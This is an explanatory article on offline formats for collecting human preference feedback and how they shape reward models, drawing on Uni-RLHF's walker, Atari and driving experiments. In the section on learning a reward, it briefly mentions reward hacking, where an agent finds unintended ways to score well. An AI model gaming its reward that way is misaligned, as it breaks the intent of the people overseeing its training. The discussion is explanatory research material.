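# Formats for collecting human preference feedback offline, and how they shape learned reward models

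## Reward models, human labels and offline collection

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to behave in ways that earn a high numerical reward. In textbook problems, a programmer supplies the reward as a formula, such as the score in a game. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the formula with human judgments. People judge samples of behaviour, a neural network called a reward model learns to predict their judgments, and the program then trains to earn a high score from the network. Researchers developed RLHF largely on games and simulated robots, and most people first encountered it through ChatGPT. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists it as one of the three main methods for refining current language models, along with imitation of example answers and reinforcement learning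 on problems whose answers a computer can check.

People can judge behaviour in several formats. Someone who watches a robot walk can pick the better of two clips, compare the clips on speed and posture separately, rate a single clip as bad, average or good, draw boxes around whatever matters in the picture, or mark the moment when something decisive happens. Each format records a different part of the person's opinion, so a reward model may learn something different from each, even when the same people judge the same behaviour. For example, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, note that a person who compares two poor performances can call them equal but cannot say that both are poor.

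### A walking robot as the example

Walker2d is a simulated robot with a torso and two legs that researchers use as a standard test. The program that controls it is called the agent. At each short time step, the agent receives the state, a list of numbers such as the positions and speeds of the joints, and returns an action, which here is how hard to twist each joint. The simulator then computes the next state, and the cycle repeats until the run ends. The rule the agent uses to choose an action from the state is called the policy, and it is now nearly always a neural network.

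A reward is a number attached to one step. Suppose the robot earns 1 for every step in which it moves forward and 0 otherwise. A short stretch of a run is a segment, and the sum of the rewards over it is the return: a segment of 50 steps, 40 of them forward, has a return of 40. (Many algorithms shrink later rewards a little before adding them up, so that early success counts for more.)

Software turns the segment into a video clip for a person to judge. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), on which much later work builds, used clips of one to two seconds. Contractors took three to five seconds on average to compare a pair of clips.

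### Why people learn a reward instead of writing one

A reward formula for walking can be as simple as distance travelled, but that does nothing to discourage a robot from slipping along or hopping on one leg. Harder tasks need longer formulas. *Uni-RLHF* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) uses one with eight terms for a simulated car, including +20 for reaching the goal, −40 for a collision, −6 for leaving the road or driving the wrong way, −1 for changing lanes and −0.3 for every time step. Yuan and colleagues settled on these values by repeated adjustment, and no principle makes a collision exactly forty times as bad as a lane change.

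According to Kharyal and colleagues, practitioners usually adjust the reward formula by informal trial and error until the agent behaves acceptably. The agent may still find an unintended way to score well on the formula, a failure known as reward hacking.

People can often judge a behaviour more easily than they can specify or demonstrate it. Few people could write a formula for a good backflip, and nobody can demonstrate one in a one-legged robot's body, but most people can recognise a backflip. Christiano and colleagues trained such a robot to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time, using 900 comparisons that they made themselves in under an hour.

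People can't give every reward directly because the agent may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and no one can watch all of it. The reward model extends a small number of human judgments to the rest of that experience. In the same 2017 experiments, people judged less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

Labeling still takes time, and a hand-written formula often contains useful knowledge that learning a reward from scratch discards. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method in which a person writes an imperfect reward and an algorithm corrects it using human preferences. On benchmarks designed to provoke reward hacking, this method did substantially better than learning the whole reward from preferences.

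### The offline pipeline

In offline collection, people label a fixed set of recordings, whereas in live feedback they label behaviour that the agent produces while it trains. Yuan and colleagues' procedure for the walker shows each stage of offline collection.

Offline collection begins with recorded behaviour, such as a public dataset of walker runs, some clumsy and some skilled. Each run is stored step by step as states and actions, and the researchers leave out the rewards that came with the data. A program then chooses which segments people will see. It can pick pairs at random, or it can train several copies of a reward model on a few early labels and pick the pairs on which the copies disagree most. With only 100 labels for a hopping robot, selection by disagreement raised the final policy's score from about 43 to 63 on a scale where 100 is expert level. But Christiano and colleagues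 found that this method made results worse on some tasks.

Yuan and colleagues paid about 100 people with no background in robotics to label clips using written rules. For the walker, annotators were told to prefer the clip in which the robot got further to the right, unless that robot was about to fall or walked abnormally and the other walked normally. They could choose "equal" if the rules did not settle the comparison. Much of what looks like human preference in these labels is therefore the researchers' own definition of good walking. Annotators were also told to favor low energy use, which is hard to see in a clip. Christiano and colleagues had removed the energy-related penalty from their robot tasks because viewers cannot see how much torque a joint applies.

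Software stores each judgment in a fixed encoding. For a comparison of two segments, (1, 0) means the first is better, (0, 1) means the second is better, and (0.5, 0.5) means they are equally good. The database keeps the label with both segments.

The reward model trains on these entries. In its simplest version, it is a small network that takes the state and action at one step and outputs one number, the predicted reward for that step. Adding up its outputs over a segment gives a predicted return, and training adjusts the network until the predicted returns agree with the labels. In every format, the annotator judges a whole segment, but the network has to predict a reward for each step. The labels don't identify which steps made the segment good, so the network must infer this from many overlapping examples.

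Once trained, the reward model assigns a reward to every step in the dataset, including the large majority that no person ever saw. An offline reinforcement learning algorithm then trains a policy on this relabelled dataset without any new trials, so the walker first runs the policy when the researchers test it.

### The same steps for a chatbot

With a language model, the prompt serves as the state and the whole answer is the action. The dataset consists of prompts, each with two or more candidate answers, usually written by language models. People label the answers, for instance by choosing the better of two. The reward model is a language model with a small extra layer. It reads the prompt and an answer and outputs one score. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose training method ChatGPT followed, used about 33,000 prompts at this stage, according to Lambert.

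Learning a reward model is simpler for language models than for the walker. Lambert describes the usual set-up as a single step: the answer does not determine the next prompt, and the score applies to the whole answer, so no one has to divide it among parts of the answer. The policy also starts out competent, since the language model can already write.

Developers then use the scores in one of two ways. In fine-tuning, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm trains the language model to produce more answers like the high-scoring ones, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. The labels are collected offline, but the language model is trained online, because it keeps producing new text that no annotator has judged. Best-of-n selection involves no further training. The language model writes n answers to a prompt, the reward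 model scores them, and the user gets the highest-scoring one. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models this way with n set at 16.

### Squared error and cross-entropy

Training a network means reducing a loss, a number that measures how far its predictions are from the labels. Two losses are common in work on human feedback. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) uses both, one for ratings and the other for comparisons.

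Squared error suits numeric labels. If a person rates a clip 8 out of 10 and the reward model predicts a return of 6, the loss is (8 − 6)² = 4. Doubling the error quadruples the loss, so large errors weigh heavily.

Cross-entropy loss suits labels that record a choice. It requires a predicted probability for each option. For two clips, a formula called the Bradley-Terry model calculates these probabilities from the difference between the clips' predicted returns. Equal returns give each clip a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead gives the leading clip about 73%. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the predicted probability of the option the person chose. With a one-point lead, the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31, if the person chose the leading clip, and about 1.31 if they chose the other.

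Cross-entropy on comparisons depends only on the difference between two returns, so returns of 5 and 4 produce the same loss as returns of 105 and 104. A model trained on comparisons therefore has no fixed zero, and its score for a single clip means little by itself. Squared error against a rating of 8 does fix the level. Pairing comparisons with cross-entropy and ratings with squared error is conventional but not required. Yuan and colleagues describe how to train on the ratings "bad", "average" and "good" with cross-entropy, by having the model predict which of the three a person would give.

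The choice of label format can affect the result even when the labels contain no human error. Christiano and colleagues tested this with labels computed from the true reward. They trained one reward model on comparisons and another, using squared error, on the exact return of each segment, which is strictly more information. Comparisons worked much better on simulated robots. The researchers suggest this was probably because returns varied so widely in size that they were hard to predict. On Atari games, neither was consistently better.

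### How to tell whether a reward model is good

The most common measure of a reward model is its accuracy on labels held out from training. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines this in the standard way, as the share of unseen pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing yields 50%. Malik and colleagues make most of their test harder by having the model pick the one right answer out of four, where guessing yields 25%. For robots, *Position* (2026) compares how three recent reward models and humans rank the same runs. On tool use, the most delicate task, the models' rankings matched human rankings on only 52 to 62% of pairs.

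Accuracy has two weaknesses as a measure for comparing formats. First, predicting which of two clips a person prefers is a different test from predicting which of three ratings a person gives, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Second, measured accuracy can mislead if the test answers differ much from the outputs a policy produces during training, as *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out.

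Where a true reward exists, as in most simulators, researchers can instead compute the correlation between the model's predicted rewards and the true ones. A correlation of 1 means that the two rise and fall in perfect proportion, and 0 means that they have no linear relation. This method works for any feedback format, but not for most tasks that need human feedback, because nobody knows the true reward for, say, a helpful answer.

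A reward model's correlation with the true reward is a poor guide to how well a policy trained on it will perform. Metz and colleagues trained policies on reward models learned from simulated feedback. On Ant, a four-legged robot, the predictions correlated highly with the true reward, but the policy was mediocre. On Humanoid the correlation was low, yet some policies came close to expert level. A reward model with low correlation can still train a good policy because the reward needs to favour the better action at each point, and very different sets of values can do that. A model can also be right about the recorded states but wrong about the ones a new policy reaches.

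The last thing to measure is the quality of the policy itself, which is what people ultimately want but takes the most resources to measure. Malik and colleagues tested how well their benchmark, built mainly on accuracy, predicts it. Across 113 reward models, benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results in best-of-16 selection. The benchmark predicted fine-tuning results less well. Among the 17 reward models they used to train a policy, those scoring from about 50 to 68 on the benchmark gave similarly good results, and some of the highest scorers did badly when they came from a different family of language models than the policy.

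A policy's quality also depends on the algorithm that trains it. Yuan and colleagues trained a simple reward model on the crowd's comparisons of walker clips and passed its rewards to several offline algorithms. On one walker dataset, implicit Q-learning scored 78, close to the 81 it scored with the hand-written reward. TD3BC, another standard algorithm, scored 26 with the same labels and the same kind of reward model.

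## Five feedback formats on one labelling platform

Yuan and colleagues collected their walker comparisons on Uni-RLHF, a web-based labelling platform that they built and presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2024. Earlier open tools suited small labelling jobs in particular formats, and most benchmarks replaced human labels with scripted ones, which a program computed from a known reward function. Uni-RLHF supports five feedback formats: comparative, attribute, evaluative, visual and keypoint.

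### How a click becomes a label

One of the platform's four parts is a dataset interface, which loads recorded behaviour and replays it as video. It works with standard collections of simulated robots, Atari games, driving scenarios and grid-world puzzles, and a researcher can add another by writing three functions to load the data, sample segments and draw them. According to the platform's documentation, *Uni-RLHF-Platform*, a new dataset needs only the agent's observations and a marker for where each run ends, not rewards.

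A query sampler picks which segments annotators see, either at random or by a rule such as disagreement among reward models. The annotation interface shows them beside a description of the task, with controls that suit the format: buttons for choosing a clip, a tool for drawing boxes on an image, or a tool for capturing a frame from a video. A translator then encodes each response and writes it to a shared database, which lets many annotators work independently at the same time.

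The translator's output differs by format, and so does the network that trains on it.

| Format | What the annotator sees and does | Stored label | What the label trains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative | Watches two clips and picks the better one, or "equal" | Both segments, with (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0.5, 0.5) | A reward model |
| Attribute | Watches two clips and, for each named quality, picks the clip that shows more of it, or "equal" | Both segments, with one such pair of numbers for each quality | A model of how strongly a segment shows each quality; its outputs then produce comparisons for a reward model |
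| Evaluative | Watches one clip and rates it, for instance as bad, average or good | The segment, with a whole number from 0 to n − 1 for n rating levels | A reward model |
| Visual | Looks at an image in which software has boxed every object, and removes the boxes around irrelevant ones | The image, with the corner coordinates of each remaining box | A predictor of which parts of an image matter; its output becomes an extra input to the policy |
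| Keypoint | Watches one clip and marks the decisive moments | The segment, with a list of time steps | A predictor of the nearest key state; its output becomes an extra input to the policy |

### What the labels train

Comparative and evaluative labels train a reward model directly. For ratings, the software divides the range of predicted returns into one band per rating level, and the model learns to put each segment in the band that matches the annotator's rating.

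Attribute labels train the reward model indirectly. A first network learns from them to score every segment between 0 and 1 on each quality, such as speed or torso height. The researchers set a target, for example a high torso at medium speed. Software then compares pairs of segments and labels the one whose scores are closer to the target as better. The reward model trains on these computed comparisons and takes the target as an additional input, so one set of human labels can serve many goals. Whoever sets the target, rather than an annotator, decides which segment is better overall.

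Visual and keypoint labels are not used to train a reward model. In the visual format, a network learns from boxes drawn around objects in the image to produce a saliency map, which scores each pixel's importance from 0 to 1. The policy receives this map as a fourth channel alongside the image's red, green and blue channels. In Yuan and colleagues' Atari example, software has boxed the characters, a key, some monsters and the ladders, and the annotator removes the boxes around the ladders as distractions.

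In the keypoint format, the predictor takes the current state and outputs the state at the closest marked moment. Suppose an agent has to pick up a key, unlock a door and walk to a target square. An annotator marks the steps at which the agent gets the key and opens the door. When a new agent starts near the key, the predictor should output something like "standing at the key". The policy receives this as a subgoal, along with the actual state.

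Neither predictor provides a reward, so the policy still needs one from another source. Yuan and colleagues tested keypoints in mazes that already had a sparse reward. Measures for reward models, such as accuracy on unseen comparisons or correlation with the true reward, don't apply to these two formats, so researchers have to judge them by how well the policy performs.

Mistakes in the labels should also have different effects. If annotators consistently prefer the wrong clips, the reward model gives the wrong behaviour higher reward, and a better training algorithm will only produce more of it. If they box the wrong objects, the policy gets a misleading extra input but the reward stays the same, so the policy can in principle learn to ignore that input. However, developers can discard a reward model after training, while a saliency or keypoint predictor has to run whenever the policy does.

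### Which formats have data behind them

Yuan and colleagues tested only comparisons on a large scale, because comparisons apply to almost any task and crowd workers need little training to make them. They tried attribute feedback on one simulated walker and keypoints in two mazes, and described both experiments as a starting point for others. They ran no experiments with evaluative or visual feedback, so their suggestion that rating one clip may be less demanding than comparing two is untested in their own work. For these two formats, the platform offers an interface, an encoding and a training recipe adapted from earlier research.

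In 2025, Metz and colleagues wrote that the Uni-RLHF team had described five feedback types but collected datasets for only two. The team's list of 30 datasets also covers only two types: 29 sets of comparisons with 2,000 pairs of clips each, and one attribute set with 4,000 pairs. But the Uni-RLHF paper also reports training on human keypoint labels from the two mazes and reproduces the instructions given to the annotators, so the team collected labels in a third format that it didn't list.

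The code accompanying the paper, *Clean-Offline-RLHF* (2024), includes crowd labels, scripted labels for comparison, and scripts for training reward models on pairs of clips. Its documentation doesn't mention attribute or keypoint labels, so outside researchers may have even less to work with.

The collection's 30 listed datasets hold about 62,000 labelled pairs in all, which is a lot of human work for robot and game tasks. Yuan and colleagues' conference poster gives the size as 15 million annotations, but according to the paper, that figure counts time steps in the clips. One set of 2,000 pairs, with 200 steps in each clip, contains 800,000 steps.

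These results can't be used to rank the formats, because each format had its own tasks. The study used comparisons on standard robot benchmarks, Atari games and simulated driving. It used attribute labels on a different walker, and keypoints on mazes that appear nowhere else in the study. Yuan and colleagues list comparing formats and combining several on one task as future work.

### Other ways of sorting feedback

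The five formats are one way to classify feedback, and researchers with different purposes have classified it differently. The survey *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026) sorts feedback by the form of the judgment. Ordinal feedback ranks answers, either in pairs or in a longer list. Cardinal feedback gives an answer an absolute score, or several scores for different qualities. Linguistic feedback consists of words, such as a rewritten answer or a comment asking for a more formal tone. The survey separately considers whether the feedback covers one turn or a longer interaction, whether it comes from a person, a model or an automatic check, and whether it applies to the final result or to steps along the way.

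Comparative feedback is ordinal in this scheme. The survey classes labels such as "poor" and "good" as cardinal, which makes evaluative feedback cardinal too, but this uses the word loosely. A three-level rating is absolute because it applies to one clip on its own, but it doesn't show whether the step from bad to average is as large as the step from average to good. Attribute feedback falls between the two groups because the survey's category for several qualities assumes a score on each, whereas Uni-RLHF's annotators only say which clip has more of each quality. Visual marks have no obvious place in the scheme, and the survey names feedback on parts of an image or clip as a challenge for extending it beyond text.

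The survey also measured how much each form of feedback adds to the others. In HelpSteer3, a dataset with preferences, scores and written comments on language-model answers, binary preferences held most of the information needed to recover the annotators' combined preference, and scores and comments added a little. This result only weakly supports collecting preferences alone, because the quantity to recover was itself a preference. The survey similarly notes that finding where a chain of reasoning went wrong requires richer feedback than a choice between two answers.

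In *RLHF-Blender*, Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2023) describe another configurable labelling interface, designed for studying the people who give feedback and how the quality of that feedback varies with its type, the task, the stage of training, and the annotator's personality, knowledge and effort. Their five types of feedback are evaluative, comparative, corrective, demonstrative and descriptive. Corrective feedback improves on a flawed attempt, while demonstrative feedback shows how to do the task from scratch.

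In all of Uni-RLHF's formats, people judge or mark existing behaviour, and none of the formats includes corrections or demonstrations. This suits offline collection, and annotators don't have to control a robot. RLHF-Blender encodes feedback along six dimensions, one of which is whether the feedback concerns behaviour the person observed or behaviour the person produced. Other dimensions record whether the judgment is absolute or relative, and whether it concerns a whole behaviour or only certain features.

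Descriptive feedback, which includes highlighting important features and specifying a desired goal state, is the category closest to Uni-RLHF's visual and keypoint labels. In RLHF-Blender, Metz and colleagues suggest using it to constrain the reward model, for example by requiring a higher predicted reward when a desirable feature is present. Uni-RLHF sends similar marks to the policy instead, so whether a format trains a reward model is partly a design decision by Yuan and colleagues. To use the marks as reward constraints, annotators would also have to say whether each marked feature is desirable, because a box in Uni-RLHF looks the same around a key as around a monster.

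### Feedback as a choice among options

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, look for what the types have in common. They propose treating every piece of feedback as a choice that a person makes, more or less rationally, from a set of options. To use a new type of feedback, a researcher has to specify two things. One is the set of options, C, which may be visible to the person or only implied. The other is a grounding function, ψ, which turns each option into robot behaviour, because a reward function can score behaviour but can't score a sentence or the press of a button. The probability that the person chooses option c is then

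P(c) = exp(β · r(ψ(c))) / Σ exp(β · r(ψ(c′))),

where r is the reward for the whole behaviour and the sum runs over every option c′ in C. The number β describes how reliably the person chooses. At β = 0 the choice is random, and as β grows, the best option becomes nearly certain. For a comparison, the options are the two clips, and each clip is its own grounding. With β = 1, the formula is then exactly the Bradley-Terry model.

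The off switch is a less obvious case. Suppose a robot carrying soup is about to cross a white rug, and its owner switches it off. The owner could have done nothing and let the robot finish its planned route, but instead chose a run in which the robot follows that route up to the moment of the press and then stands still. The press therefore amounts to a comparison between two runs, even though the owner never saw either in full.

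Under one candidate reward function, the rug doesn't matter, and finishing the route is worth 2 points more than stopping. Under another, the rug matters a great deal, and finishing is worth 2 points less. With β = 1, the owner would press the button with a probability of about 12% under the first function and 88% under the second. If both functions were equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives the second a probability of about 88% after the owner presses the button.

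If each judgment depends only on the reward, a researcher can multiply the probabilities of a comparison, a demonstration and a press of the off switch, and fit a single reward function to all three. The same mathematics can estimate which type of feedback would be most informative to ask for next. In small experiments by Jeon and colleagues, demonstrations were the best choice early, when little was known about the reward, and comparisons were better later for refining it.

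The main risk is guessing wrong about which options the person had. If the owner was in another room and never saw the robot approach the rug, they did not choose to do nothing, but the formula would still count their silence as approval. According to the meta-review from NeurIPS (2020), which accepted the paper, reviewers initially suspected that the framework was closer to a literature review than to a new result, but later agreed that it helps researchers compare types of feedback.

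Of Uni-RLHF's formats, comparisons fit the framework exactly. Attribute labels fit if the strength of one quality replaces the reward, since an annotator who picks the faster walker isn't saying that it walks better. Ratings are harder to fit. Metz and colleagues (2025) define the options for a rating as the same clip paired with every possible score, and ground each option in that clip. Every option then has the same reward, so the choice formula gives each of ten scores a probability of 10%, however good or bad the clip is. In practice, they use squared error for ratings instead of the choice formula.

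Jeon and colleagues instead treat simple praise as a choice of what the robot did, and punishment as a choice of what the person had expected it to do. They do so because experiments have found that people praise or punish a robot according to how well it does relative to their expectations. This restores a real choice between two behaviours, but someone has to guess what the person expected.

Keypoints most closely match a hypothetical feedback type that Jeon and colleagues call credit assignment, in which a person picks the stretch of a run with the highest reward. But keypoints mark decisive moments, which may not have high reward. Uni-RLHF's maze annotators marked turns and other key movements, and a reward model that treated these as the best parts of the run could reward the agent for turning corners. In other tasks, the decisive moment may be a mistake, such as the stumble that makes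 a walker fall.

Visual marks fit worst, because there is no natural way to turn a box into behaviour. An annotator who leaves the box around a monster indicates that a good policy should account for the monster. That narrows down what the policy should depend on, but it doesn't rank any run above another, which the formula requires. Jeon and colleagues accept that their framework won't cover every type of feedback.

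## Comparisons: crowd workers judging pairs of clips

Comparisons are the only format that Yuan and colleagues tested on a large scale, so their study helps show what a reward model learns when ordinary paid workers choose between clips. On many tasks, policies trained on the workers' choices scored nearly as well as those trained on hand-written rewards. It is less clear how much of that success comes from the choices themselves, because the workers followed written rules that resemble the hand-written rewards, and offline algorithms sometimes produce good policies from rewards that are plainly wrong.

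### From a choice to a reward

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published their model in 1952. If R₁ and R₂ are the predicted returns of two clips, the probability that a person prefers the first is

P = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂))).

Returns of 2 and 1 give 7.39 / (7.39 + 2.72), or 0.73. For a label (y₁, y₂), the cross-entropy loss is

loss = −y₁ ln P − y₂ ln(1 − P).

The slope of this loss with respect to the gap R₁ − R₂ is P − y₁, where y₁ is the first number in the label. Training therefore increases the gap when P is below y₁ and decreases it when P is above y₁.

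No finite gap between the returns can make P match the label (1, 0) exactly, because P would have to reach 1. The loss is 0.31 at a gap of 1, 0.05 at a gap of 3 and 0.007 at a gap of 5, so training keeps pushing the returns apart, but more and more weakly. In practice, other comparisons limit the gap, since a clip similar to the loser may win one of them. Yuan and colleagues' simplest network also restricts the reward for each step to between −1 and 1.

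The label (0.5, 0.5) trains the model to predict equal returns for the two clips, so a tie is informative. If an annotator calls two clips equal, the loss is 0.81 when the model predicts returns of 2 and 1, compared with 0.69 when it predicts equal returns. With the label (0.75, 0.25), the loss is lowest when the predicted return of the first clip exceeds that of the second by ln(0.75/0.25) = ln 3, or about 1.10. Over a clip of 200 steps, that is an average difference of only 0.0055 per step.

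Uni-RLHF's annotators could only choose a clip or "equal". Yuan and colleagues mention (0.75, 0.25) as a possible label for a slight preference, which would need no change to the loss. If four people judge the same pair and three choose the first clip, their average loss is the same as the loss for that label. A reward gap of 1.10 between the clips can therefore mean that everyone slightly prefers one clip or that a quarter of people firmly prefer the other.

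### Judgments that don't fit the formula

Because the model gives each clip a single score, the odds have to multiply. If people prefer clip A to clip B by 3 to 1, and B to C by 3 to 1, the model implies that they prefer A to C by 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Real choices may not follow this pattern, and can even form a cycle, for example if people judge A against B on speed, B against C on posture, and C against A on balance.

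Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove that in such cases, given enough data, training finds the Bradley-Terry model closest to the real choice frequencies. The closest model has the lowest average Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how poorly one set of probabilities approximates another, with each pair weighted by how often it appears in the data.

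Suppose clip A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 75% of the time. If all three pairs are equally common in the data, the best-fitting reward model gives every clip the same score and predicts 50% for each pair. If nearly all the data compare A with B, the model gets that pair right but predicts the wrong winner for the other two. Which pairs people compare can therefore change the learned reward even if their preferences don't change.

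In an experiment with artificial data, Pukdee and colleagues trained one set of models on choices that fit the Bradley-Terry formula and another on choices that did not. After about 131,000 comparisons, the scores in both sets were close to the best available Bradley-Terry scores. But the predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points where the choices didn't fit, compared with 2.8 where they did, and more data can't remove this extra error.

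They also state that the formula always fits when the preferred and rejected answers to a given prompt are drawn independently from two separate sources. A dataset breaks this condition if, say, someone wrote each preferred answer by editing the rejected one.

The comparisons also have to connect the options. If annotators compare skilled walks only with skilled walks, and clumsy ones only with clumsy ones, the labels don't directly determine the gap in reward between the two groups. Pukdee and colleagues tested for this problem in language data by training reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets and testing them all on UltraFeedback, a general collection of instructions and answers. The model trained on UltraFeedback's own pairs reached 82% accuracy. Two models trained on safety-focused datasets, whose data were poorly connected to the test pairs, reached 74% and 75%.

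The formula allows for human error mainly on close calls. It treats a wrong click on an obvious pair as very unlikely, and such clicks can do a lot of harm to training. In *Residual Reward Models*, Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated robot arm to press a button using scripted comparisons, then flipped some of the labels at random. An existing preference-learning method succeeded in 16% of attempts with 10% of labels flipped, and in about 2% with 15% flipped. Starting the method from a rough hand-written reward raised success to 99% and 46%, respectively.

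### Training and checking the annotators

Yuan and colleagues had good reason to worry about careless labels. Their roughly 100 workers were aged 18 to 45 and came from many professions. For most tasks, they labelled 2,000 pairs of clips, with each clip lasting two to four seconds. The researchers gave them a task description, rules for judging and five worked examples, each analysed in detail. For Atari games, workers also had to play the game for at least ten minutes.

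The researchers mixed in a small set of clips they had labelled themselves, and discarded workers' labels that fell below an accuracy threshold on this set. They also checked labels as they came in and rewrote the instructions when they saw recurring problems.

To test these measures, experts labelled 300 clips from a driving task in which a car turns left at a junction. Five crowd workers then labelled 100 clips in each of three conditions: with only the task description, with the worked examples added, and with the filter added as well. Agreement with the experts rose with each addition and reached 98% in the third condition.

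Some of the improvement in this figure is automatic, because the filter removes labels that disagree with experts. The rules for the left turn also make agreement easier by leaving little room for opinion. A car that reaches the finish beats one that doesn't, a car that crashes or leaves the road loses to one that doesn't, and otherwise the faster car wins, with ties allowed if the average speeds differ by less than 0.2 metres per second. The workers showed that they could apply a short checklist accurately. Judging whether a robot walks "abnormally" takes more interpretation, and the study reports no agreement figure for that task.

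### Crowd labels, scripted labels and hand-written rewards

For each task, Yuan and colleagues trained policies on the hand-written reward, on a reward model trained on scripted labels, and on a reward model trained on crowd labels. The scripted labels always favour the clip with the higher return under the hand-written reward, so they contain no human error.

The robot tasks come from D4RL, a standard collection of recorded behaviour. They include running and hopping robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator, a four-legged robot in a maze, and a robot hand that handles a pen, a door and a hammer. The table gives average scores for three offline algorithms, on a scale where 0 is random behaviour and 100 is expert level. "Simple" is a small network that scores one step at a time, and "transformer" is a larger one that also uses earlier steps.

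| Tasks | Algorithm | Hand-written reward | Scripted, simple | Scripted, transformer | Crowd, simple | Crowd, transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuJoCo running and hopping | IQL | 81.6 | 73.7 | 69.9 | 73.3 | 69.1 |
| | CQL | 78.3 | 50.9 | 52.1 | 50.1 | 55.7 |
| | TD3BC | 76.5 | 74.8 | 63.3 | 51.9 | 71.8 |
| Mazes | IQL | 57.2 | 58.9 | 57.7 | 55.9 | 56.1 |
| | CQL | 50.7 | 29.3 | 45.6 | 37.1 | 50.1 |
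| | TD3BC | 19.3 | 28.4 | 21.6 | 23.8 | 25.4 |
| Robot hand | IQL | 59.4 | 53.5 | 55.4 | 49.3 | 54.1 |
| | CQL | 2.1 | 42.4 | 41.6 | 40.2 | 42.2 |
| | TD3BC | 14.2 | 2.6 | 5.4 | 1.8 | 5.6 |

IQL (implicit Q-learning) was the most reliable algorithm. On the MuJoCo tasks, replacing the hand-written reward with a learned one lowered its score by about 8 points with the simple network and about 12 with the transformer. With either network, the scores were almost the same whether people or a script supplied the labels. The loss probably comes from reducing a detailed reward to 2,000 choices and then reconstructing the reward from them. Human error can't explain it, because it also occurs with the script's error-free labels.

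Other algorithms were more sensitive to the source of the labels. With the simple network on the MuJoCo tasks, TD3BC scored 74.8 on scripted labels and 51.9 on crowd labels. But each result averages only three training runs, and these varied widely. On one hopper dataset, the crowd-label score was 48 with a standard deviation of 40.5. The paper also lists identical walker scores, to two decimal places, for TD3BC and IQL with the hand-written reward. This looks like a copying error, so the TD3BC baseline may be slightly off.

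In the robot-hand experiments, CQL (conservative Q-learning) scored 40.2 with a reward learned from crowd labels and 2.1 with the hand-written reward. It did just as well with a reward learned from scripted labels, so the improvement evidently came from replacing the original reward with a learned one, regardless of who labelled the clips.

Neither kind of label is clearly better across the table. Scripted labels scored higher in eight of the nine rows with the simple network, but crowd labels scored higher in six with the transformer.

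Yuan and colleagues make a stronger claim about Atari, where they say crowd labels consistently beat scripted ones. The next table gives those results with standard deviations, along with success rates for simulated driving. The games use different scoring scales, so scores are comparable only within a row.

| Task | Hand-written reward | Scripted labels | Crowd labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 78.2 ± 7.8 | 62.4 ± 7.8 | 64.5 ± 10.6 |
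| Breakout | 79.9 ± 42.0 | 3.0 ± 1.0 | 33.5 ± 10.8 |
| Enduro | 196.9 ± 4.9 | 189.5 ± 8.3 | 191.5 ± 8.3 |
| Pong | 14.5 ± 2.6 | 18.5 ± 2.2 | 18.6 ± 2.1 |
| Qbert | 11,013 ± 1,656 | 8,171 ± 2,388 | 11,302 ± 313 |
| Driving: cruising | 71% ± 3 | 55% ± 1 | 62% ± 3 |
| Driving: left turn | 53% ± 3 | 52% ± 3 | 70% ± 3 |
| Driving: avoiding cars that cut in | 85% ± 4 | 81% ± 3 | 80% ± 3 |

Agents trained on crowd labels scored higher than those trained on scripted labels in all five games, but in Boxing, Enduro and Pong the difference is much smaller than the variation between runs. Breakout is the one clear case, and even there crowd labels led to less than half the score achieved with the hand-written reward. Yuan and colleagues suggest that people notice details that a simple sum of rewards misses. This is plausible for Breakout, where a two-second clip may contain no points for a script to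 count, but a person can still see that the paddle is about to miss the ball.

Cars trained on crowd labels averaged 71% success across the three driving tasks, compared with 70% for cars trained on the hand-written reward. A large gain on the left turn made up for losses on the other two tasks. Yuan and colleagues describe the crowd-trained cars as more conservative, and show one waiting at the junction where a car trained on the hand-written reward hits the vehicle ahead. The average speeds only partly support this, because the crowd-trained cars were slower when cruising (12.6 compared with 13.7) but slightly faster on the left turn.

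### Different networks, same labels

The simple network assumes that an annotator's choice depends on the unweighted sum of the rewards for each step, and that each reward depends only on what is happening at that step. A person watching a walker may instead decide based on a single stumble. *Preference Transformer* (2023) introduced a reward model that drops both assumptions. It predicts the reward for a step from the steps leading up to it, and it learns how much each step counts toward the annotator's choice. The formula for the probability stays the same, except that it uses a weighted sum.

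Yuan and colleagues built their transformer on this design and concluded that, with crowd labels, it was more stable and better on average than the simple network. The transformer had the higher average in eight of the nine rows of the robot table. The exception was IQL on the MuJoCo tasks, the best-scoring combination, where the transformer scored 69.1 and the simple network 73.3.

A single dataset causes that reversal. On hopper recordings of mixed quality, the simple network scored 87.1 and the transformer 22.7, with similarly low scores in all three transformer runs. Over the other eight datasets, the transformer averaged 74.9 and the simple network 71.6. The transformer is usually the better choice, but it can fail badly on a particular dataset, and someone without a true reward to check against might not notice.

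Other researchers have since reused the crowd labels to test new reward models. *DPR* (Pang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) replaces both networks with a diffusion model, the type of network behind many image generators. A diffusion model learns to identify noise added to its training data, and it makes larger errors on unfamiliar data. Training in DPR reduces the error on steps from preferred clips and increases it on steps from rejected clips, so a low error on a new step means a high reward.

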